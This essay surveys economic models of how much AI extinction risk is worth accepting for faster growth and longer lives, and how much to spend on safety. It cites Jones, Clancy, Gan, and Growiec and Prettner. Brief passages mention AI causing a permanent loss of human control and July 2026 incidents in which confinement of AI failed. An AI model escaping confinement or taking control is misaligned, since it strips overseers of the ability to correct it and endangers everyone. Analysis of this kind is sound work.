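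The newest version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". A passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) adds that if risk rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments, the safest growth rate can be finite, but it is above zero as long as any state risk exists.

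That conclusion is weaker than it may seem, because a positive growth rate can still be slower than today's. Suppose that at the present pace humanity faces a total state risk of 10% and a total step risk of 5%, and that doubling the pace would halve the state risk and double the step risk. The safest pace is then about 1.4 times the present one. If the step risk is 20% instead, the safest pace is about 0.7 times the present one, so slowing down would be safer. 2PM, a business newsletter, nevertheless takes the paper to show that slowing down usually makes civilization less safe.

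### Which kind of risk does AI bring?

AI brings both kinds of risk. Running a powerful AI system creates new chances for harm every day, and training a more powerful one brings unknown risks. Faster, please!'s *AI acceleration*, an optimistic newsletter article from early 2025, applies the model to AI and warns that slowing AI down may be the biggest risk. It argues that if making AI safe takes ten steps, taking them in five years instead of twenty shortens our exposure to danger. This is right if the danger builds up year by year. If each step carries its own risk, the total is the same at either speed, and if people need the time to make the next step safe, going faster raises the total.

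The article also takes a result about technology as a whole too far by applying it to AI alone. Speeding up only AI could bring its dangers sooner without speeding up the laws, treaties and biological defences that might contain them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies, since faster growth helps in their model partly by bringing strict regulation sooner.

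We can roughly estimate how much risk from other sources a delay to AI would add. On Ord's figures, everything except AI poses a risk of existential catastrophe of about 9% per century, or about 0.09% a year. Even if safe AI would immediately end all those other dangers, a one-year delay would therefore add only about 0.09 percentage points of risk. Someone who sees a 10% one-off risk from AI should welcome the delay if it cuts that risk to 9.9%. This estimate leaves out the danger from AI systems already in use and the chance that a more reckless rival takes the lead.

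*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) includes the first of these and sets a limit on delay to allow for the second. The model covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. Slowing down adds months of state risk and leaves the step risk unchanged, so it helps only if safety researchers use the extra time well.

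In Gan's scenario, the company finishes development in 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance of causing a permanent loss of human control. It can instead put all its computing power into safety research first and then catch up on development, finishing no more than a year late. Its computing power quadruples each year, so if it starts development a year late, it can match the original pace with an eighth of that power instead of half, which leaves much more for safety research. The risk falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

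The 75% comes from an example by the AI Futures Project, so it can't be evidence that AI is that dangerous. Gan stresses that nobody has measured how productive safety research is either. The scenario assumes that safety research halves the danger about every three months when all computing power is devoted to it. If the research were much less productive, no plan could meet both the safety limit and the deadline.

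People can also learn how dangerous a technology is by waiting. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a regulator who doesn't know exactly what an AI company knows or wants. Some dangers become apparent only when the company scales up its technology, and others only as time passes. They prove that a cap on the speed of scaling, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives, gives the best guarantee against the worst case. Their model has no background danger, though, so the only downside of waiting is that the benefits are delayed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) criticise other work for assuming that stagnation is perfectly safe.

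*The Economics of p(doom)* considers what happens if nobody reduces the risk. In one version, the hazard rate is proportional to the logarithm of consumption. If consumption grows five times as fast, the hazard rate at any later date is five times as high, and it never falls. The case for speeding up AI thus depends mostly on how well people respond to the danger, and the general model of growth assumes that they respond well.

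### Is faster science worth the biological risk?

Clancy, then a research fellow at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, took up a narrower question and tried to estimate whether the world would be better off if science paused for a year. Science makes people richer and healthier, but it may also let small groups engineer terrible viruses.

A simple version of the calculation involves a parent who cares equally about a child and a grandchild. A year of science brings the new viruses one year sooner, so the child faces an extra year of risk $d$. If the child dies, the grandchild is never born, so the cost is two lives. The benefits take decades to spread, so only the grandchild enjoys them. Clancy estimates that higher income is worth 0.125% of the grandchild's lifetime welfare, and longer life 0.261%. The parent breaks even when

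$$2d = 0.125\% + 0.261\%$$

which makes $d$ about 0.2% a year. Clancy's fuller models follow the whole world population and give a break-even point of 0.13% to 0.15%.

In the main version, science starts a dangerous period that lasts until something else, such as advanced AI, transforms the world. That transformation has a 2% chance of happening each year. Faster science therefore adds a year of danger by starting the period earlier, whereas in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model it also brings the end closer.

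Clancy used forecasts by the superforecasters and 14 biosecurity experts in the 2022 tournament to estimate the size of the danger. They didn't forecast these exact quantities, so Clancy derived figures consistent with their answers. The table uses the simpler of two health models for the returns to science, except in the last row, which uses both.

| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
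| Extra risk of death per person per year | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Benefit of $1 of science, compared with giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 | 326 times | 239 times |
| Extra risk of extinction per year | 0.00016% | 0.023% |
| Pausing is better if the long-run future is worth more than | 19,000 to 91,000 years of today's global welfare | 95 to 472 years of today's global welfare |

If extinction is impossible, the choice of forecasters hardly matters, because even the experts' figure, equivalent to an extra pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 was in 2021 every two and a half years, is well below the break-even point. The choice matters much more if extinction is possible. Someone who thinks humanity has 500 good years ahead should then favour the pause if they accept the experts' figure, but should want science to continue if they accept the superforecasters' figure.

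Clancy thinks there is about a 75% chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth than the experts. In the tournament, people who were better at predicting other forecasters' answers tended to give lower extinction risks. The people most worried about AI also gave higher probabilities to disasters such as asteroid impacts, which suggests general pessimism. These points are reasonable, but the superforecasters did no better than the experts on the tournament's short-run questions, so 75% now looks too high.

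Clancy thinks that if the experts are right, there is an even chance that the crucial discoveries have already been made, so a pause would come too late. He also sees an even chance that faster science would bring protection soon enough to reduce the risk. That leaves about a 6% chance that faster science isn't worth the danger of extinction.

Clancy's figures imply that a 6% chance is enough to make the pause better if the future is worth more than very roughly 2,000 years of today's welfare, even with no extinction risk in the other 94% of cases. Clancy acknowledges that the bad cases could dominate the decision, but he distrusts models that extrapolate so far beyond experience. He recommends speeding up science in general and working separately to reduce its dangers, with exceptions for unusually risky fields such as experiments that make viruses more dangerous.

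## How much extinction risk would be worth accepting for faster growth?

Clancy weighed the benefits of science against the danger of engineered viruses. Other economists have made similar calculations for AI, and the extinction risk they find worth accepting ranges from about one in three to one in 100,000. These figures depend on what people value, so they aren't forecasts. Most of the variation comes from assumptions about how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable as people get richer, and how much a year of life is worth.

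### The AI dilemma

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years, $T$, to run it. If people survive, consumption stays permanently at the level it has reached. For simplicity, the model treats the growth and the danger as arriving all at once, so $T$ measures how much society uses the AI rather than how much time passes.

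With a growth rate $g$, a hazard rate $h$ and initial consumption $c_0$, expected utility is proportional to

$$e^{-hT}\,u(c_0e^{gT})$$

Running the AI slightly longer risks losing everything, at a cost of $h\,u(c)$, and raises consumption, which is worth $g\,c\,u'(c)$. Society should stop when the two are equal, or

$$\frac{u(c)}{u'(c)\,c} = \frac{g}{h}$$

The left side is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the average American. US policymakers value a life at around $10 million, or $250,000 a year for someone with 40 years left, and average consumption is about $40,000 a year. The right side is 10% divided by 1%, or 10. So society should run the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their yearly consumption.

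How rich they must be depends on risk aversion, $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is 1, utility is logarithmic, so each doubling of consumption adds the same utility however rich people already are. With today's consumption set at 1, the value of a year of life is then $6 + \log c$. It reaches 10 when $\log c$ is 4, so people must be $e^4$, or about 55, times as rich as today. That takes 40 years at 10% growth, and the chance of surviving that long is $e^{-0.4}$, or 67%.

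If $\gamma$ is 2, the value of a year of life is $7c-1$, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%.

| Risk aversion (γ) | Years of running the AI | Rise in consumption | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57-fold | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27-fold | 2% |

If the hazard rate is 2% instead of 1%, $g/h$ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society should never switch the AI on for any of these values of $\gamma$. Jones says both hazard rates are "completely made up".

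With logarithmic utility, the best plan is to run the AI for 40 years, with a 33% extinction risk, but this is only slightly better than a much safer plan. It raises expected utility by only 12%, and stopping after 20 years would achieve nearly four-fifths of that gain with an 18% risk.

The formula also has an awkward consequence for people who have a low p(doom) because they expect AI to change little. Suppose they think AI will add 1% a year to growth and bring a 0.1% annual risk of extinction. The ratio is still 10, so they should accept the same total risk, spread over ten times as many years. If they put the risk at 0.2%, they should reject AI altogether.

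### Why longer lives change the answer

Jones's second model has a single risk of extinction when society adopts AI. Growth then rises from 2% to 10% a year, and AI may also lower the death rate. With $\gamma$ at 2, total welfare is proportional to

$$\frac{7}{0.01+m} - \frac{1}{0.01+m+g}$$

where $m$ is the yearly death rate and 0.01 is the discount rate after allowing for births. Without AI, $m$ is 1% and the formula gives 325. Faster growth raises this to about 342, so the highest risk worth accepting is $1 - 325/342$, or 4.9%. If AI also halves the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, welfare rises to 458 and the acceptable risk to 29%.

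| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

Even infinite consumption justifies little risk if $\gamma$ is 2 or more, because utility then has a maximum. When $\gamma$ is 2, the average American in the model already has a utility of 6 out of a possible 7. This limit doesn't apply to the benefit of longer lives. A person cares about the total chance of dying, whether from cancer or AI, so an AI that prevents enough ordinary deaths can make up for a substantial risk of extinction.

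The 29% figure comes almost entirely from longer life. If AI halved the death rate and left growth at 2%, the acceptable risk would still be about 26%. The strongest economic argument for accepting the risk is therefore medical, and it depends on AI doing far more than curing a few diseases.

### The gains that forecasters expect

LEAP surveyed experts about AI's benefits in its tenth wave, in June and July 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expects American life expectancy, now 79, to reach 95 by 2100 if AI progresses rapidly and 85 if it progresses slowly. The ten extra years from rapid progress would be wonderful, but they are far fewer than the hundred-year gain that Jones's example assumes.

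The median expert also expects advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050 if progress is rapid, compared with about 2% over the past two decades. The same expert sees a one-in-ten chance of at least 10% growth.

If these forecasts hold, with life expectancy rising from 85 to 95 and growth from 2% to 5%, Jones's formula gives a highest acceptable extinction risk of about 9% when $\gamma$ is 2. That assumes the benefits arrive immediately. If they start 25 years after people take the risk, the limit falls to about 5%. That is still above the AI experts' median of 3% for extinction by 2100 in the 2022 tournament, though well below what the most worried researchers expect.

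So it matters a lot whether the gains or the dangers come first. Jones originally stressed that the futures in which AI brings enormous gains are also the ones in which it is most dangerous, a link that SIEPR's *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise?* also describes. By May 2026 he was warning a Stanford audience that the dangers might arrive before the gains. His slides from the talk contrast large benefits that arrive slowly with harms that "can come quickly", which confirms Noah Smith's account of his private conversation with Jones.

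LEAP's forecasters don't expect AI to make people feel much better about their lives. The world's average life satisfaction was 5.44 out of 10 in 2025. Most median forecasts for 2040 are about 5.5 to 5.6, and they hardly depend on how fast AI progresses. If they are right, this supports a $\gamma$ of 2 or more, because the extra wealth would add little to people's satisfaction. Longer lives would still benefit people, since they could enjoy the same satisfaction for more years.

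### Would it be better to wait?

The AI dilemma is a choice between adopting AI and never adopting it, but society could also wait. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’*, an extension of Jones's work, allows for a pause to make AI safer and for economic growth without advanced AI. It shows that growth from other sources weakens the case for accepting a high risk. For example, in Jones's second model with $\gamma$ at 2, the acceptable risk would be 12% if the alternative to AI were no growth, compared with 4.9% if the alternative were 2% growth.

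A pause would delay AI's benefits, so in the same model, a ten-year pause that eliminated the extinction risk would be worthwhile only if that risk were above about 1.6%. If AI would also double life expectancy, the threshold would rise to about 6%, because many people would die during the pause.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) examine how quickly society should adopt a technology while still learning how much harm it can do. They find that adoption should be gradual, typically slow at first and faster later. Companies don't bear all the damage they cause, so they have no reason to choose the best pace themselves. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, the economists tentatively favour slowing deployment with a tax on machine learning and restrictions in particular industries.

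Waiting is most valuable when a mistake is irreversible. Suppose AI has a 5% chance of being dangerous, and its value is 100 if it is safe and -1,000 if it is dangerous. Adopting it immediately has an expected value of 45. If a year's delay would reveal whether it is safe but reduce the benefits by 5%, waiting would be worth about 90. If people could instead adopt AI now and shut down a dangerous system after losing only 10, immediate adoption would be worth 94.5.

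Acemoglu and Lensman also find that when a technology such as AI improves faster, it can be better to adopt it more slowly. This happens if the possible damage is large and rises in proportion to the technology's productivity.

However, people learn nothing by delaying AI if they can discover its harms only by using it. Gans (2024) argues that such learning by doing generally favours faster adoption, especially if society can reverse that adoption. He also warns that uncertainty about future rules discourages innovation, citing research that found the possible extension of product liability reduced patenting on medical implants by 35%.

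Both arguments are sound on their own assumptions. Hospitals can learn a lot about diagnostic AI by using it on a few patients and checking the results, but nobody should test whether an AI can take over the world by giving it a real opportunity to do so. Confined tests are the obvious alternative for such dangers, although the incidents of July 2026 show that confinement can fail.

### How much should society spend on safety?

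*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) assumes that AI will be developed anyway and considers how much to spend on making it safer. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to COVID-19, which killed about 0.3% of the people it threatened. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large.

Jones also gives a simple calculation. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than America's yearly GDP per person of about $85,000. If the danger will come within the next twenty years, society could justify paying roughly 5% of GDP a year to remove it.

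But money may not remove the whole risk. In Jones's model, spending $x$ reduces the risk of extinction to

$$\delta(x) = (1-\phi)\,\delta_0 + \phi\,\delta_0\,e^{-\alpha x}$$

where $\delta_0$ is the risk without any spending, $\phi$ is the share of it that money can remove, and $\alpha$ measures how well the spending works. In the main case, AI brings a 1% risk after ten years, money can remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that half. $\gamma$ is 2, and people care only about themselves. The model then recommends spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

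| Change from the main case | Recommended spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after 5 years | 16.9% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
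| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including risks between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs and zero in a third, usually because the risk was small and money did little to reduce it. When Jones allowed risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

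These recommendations seem much too high, even on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person and cut the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 if a life is worth $10 million. The model appears to compare ten years of spending with only one year's lost consumption. If we count the cost of all ten years, even the first dollar in the main case buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety, and the best amount to spend is zero.

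This doesn't refute the case for spending more, because nobody knows how effective the money would be. Jones has also suggested a much smaller sum, $100 billion, which is about a third of 1% of American GDP. At $10 million each, the lives of all Americans are worth about $3,400 trillion, so spending $100 billion once would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by 0.003 percentage points. That is about two and a half times the reduction the model's main case assumes for such a sum, but the first serious projects in a neglected field could easily do better. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites an estimate that the world spent only about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020.

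Governments usually spend less on extinction risks than they would if they valued every life at $10 million. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, examines American efforts to detect and deflect asteroids. On a rough estimate, the United States spent $3 billion to cut the chance of an asteroid wiping out its population by 0.0012 percentage points over ten years. This implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the comparable figure in Jones's work.

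Chevalier suggests that voters may care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths, or may find tiny probabilities hard to judge. Countries can also leave the cost of prevention to others. This problem could be worse with AI than with asteroids, because a country that ignores the danger might gain economically.

### When the best choice is not to build it

Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach much more cautious conclusions in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They consider AI that outperforms people at every economically valuable task, takes over decision-making and raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. With $\gamma$ at 2 and a discount rate of 3%, they find that society should build it only if the risk of immediate extinction is below about one in 100,000. They also find that society should never build it if the risk starts low but keeps rising as consumption grows.

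With logarithmic utility, the acceptable risk of immediate extinction rises to 45%. A good reason to distrust this version of the calculation is that it also implies society should accept certain extinction if it comes at least 42 years after the takeover. It implies this because the discount rate gives later years little weight and people would live in extraordinary luxury until then.

The limit of one in 100,000 is also hard to believe. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of bare subsistence, and their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times subsistence. With $\gamma$ at 2, a year of life is then worth about 47,000 times a year's consumption, or nearly $2 billion for the average American. In Jones's model, it is worth six times a year's consumption.

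The table shows the highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction if growth rises to 30%, first with Growiec and Prettner's assumptions and then with Jones's value of life.

| Value of a year of life | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| As Growiec and Prettner's units imply | 45% | 0.001% |
| Six times yearly consumption | 59% | 8% |

So a realistic degree of risk aversion doesn't by itself lead to near-total caution. Someone who accepts Jones's value of life would reject this AI if the risk were 10%, but accept it at 5% if there were no safer option.

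Growiec and Prettner also calculate what society should pay to make such an AI safe. Even with logarithmic utility, removing a 10% risk of immediate extinction is worth 87.5% of consumption every year forever. At 30% growth, giving up that much would mean reaching any given level of consumption only about seven years later. The figure is much less relevant to a government today, which would have to pay for safety before the boom.

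### When a tiny chance of disaster dominates

Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that the most extreme outcomes can dominate a decision if people know too little about a danger to set a limit on the damage. A distribution is fat-tailed if the probability of extreme outcomes falls unusually slowly as they get worse.

Suppose a loss of 10 has a probability of one in ten, a loss of 100 has a probability of one in a hundred, and so on without end. Each possible loss adds 1 to the expected loss, so the total is infinite. Now suppose the same losses have probabilities of one in a hundred, one in ten thousand, and so on, with each tenfold increase in the loss making it a hundred times less likely. They then add only 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, for an expected loss of about 0.11.

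Weitzman called the infinite case the dismal theorem. The economist Nordhaus points out that it holds only under special conditions, including fat tails and strong risk aversion. It also tends to justify any policy, because infinite losses on both sides can't be compared. If a tiny chance of unlimited loss is enough to stop AI, a tiny chance that AI would prevent an equally terrible disaster is enough to require it.

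The loss from extinction is finite if we count only people alive today. At $10 million each, 8.3 billion lives are worth $83,000 trillion, so a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction carries an expected loss of $83 million. The expected loss can be unlimited only if we also count an unlimited number of future people, or outcomes worse than extinction.

A more modest lesson from Weitzman's argument is that someone who is uncertain about a risk can't safely use just the most likely figure. Suppose someone is 90% sure that the chance of extinction is 0.1%, but sees a 10% chance that the worried researchers are right and it is 20%. This person should base decisions on a probability of about 2.1%, even though they think the sceptics are probably right.

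### Do future people count?

Counting future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk. If AI brings only wealth, giving the distant future more weight lowers it, because extinction becomes a greater loss. Jones shows that if $\gamma$ is above 1, the acceptable risk falls to zero as the discount rate approaches zero, even if AI would bring infinite consumption.

If AI also halves the death rate, the result reverses. In an example with very little discounting and $\gamma$ at 2, Jones finds that even a 91% chance of extinction is acceptable. The model keeps the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever, and the calculation counts all the extra people. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50%.

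These results depend heavily on AI being the only way to achieve longer lives. If safer research could double lifespans a few centuries later, people who cared equally about every generation would wait, because almost everyone who would ever live would still benefit.

A government can act before settling this question. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism’s Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more to prevent catastrophes. They think democratic governments can't base policy on the value of the distant future, because the same reasoning would also require extreme sacrifices from people alive today.

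### Who consents, and who gains?

All these models assume that somebody chooses on behalf of humanity. Splitting Infinity's *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* rightly calls a collective decision about AI "a big if". In practice, a few companies make much of the decision. Growiec and Prettner suspect that the leaders of these companies are less risk-averse than most people, since they have succeeded by taking risks, and that competition may also force them to gamble. Jones wonders whether entrepreneurs have close to logarithmic utility. He has suggested taxing AI chips to pay for safety research, because AI laboratories don't bear the risk they impose on everyone else.

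The calculations also treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same. Hardly anyone would approve a technology certain to kill 830 million people, even if it made the survivors richer. Jones notes that many people see the two cases differently, usually because extinction seems worse. Someone who thinks extinction is worse should accept less risk than the calculations imply.

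Nobody can opt out of an extinction risk the way a patient can refuse a dangerous operation. A patient also usually gets most of the benefit if the operation succeeds, whereas the benefits of faster growth would differ from person to person. Poor people have more to gain from extra consumption. With $\gamma$ at 2, Jones's first model implies that someone who consumes $20,000 a year should accept an annual extinction risk of up to 4% in return for 10% growth. For someone who consumes $80,000, the limit is about 0.8%.

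But the poor, who have the best reason to accept the risk, might get the smallest share of the growth. LEAP's median expert expects developing economies to grow by close to 6% a year in 2050 even if AI progresses rapidly, roughly the same rate as in the 2000s. Some forecasters think AI and robots could bring manufacturing back to rich countries and close off the usual route out of poverty.

Better health could help them more. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if AI progresses rapidly, compared with 1.65 million if it progresses slowly. The difference is 1.15 million deaths a year, but an extra extinction risk of only about 0.014% a year would cause as many on average.
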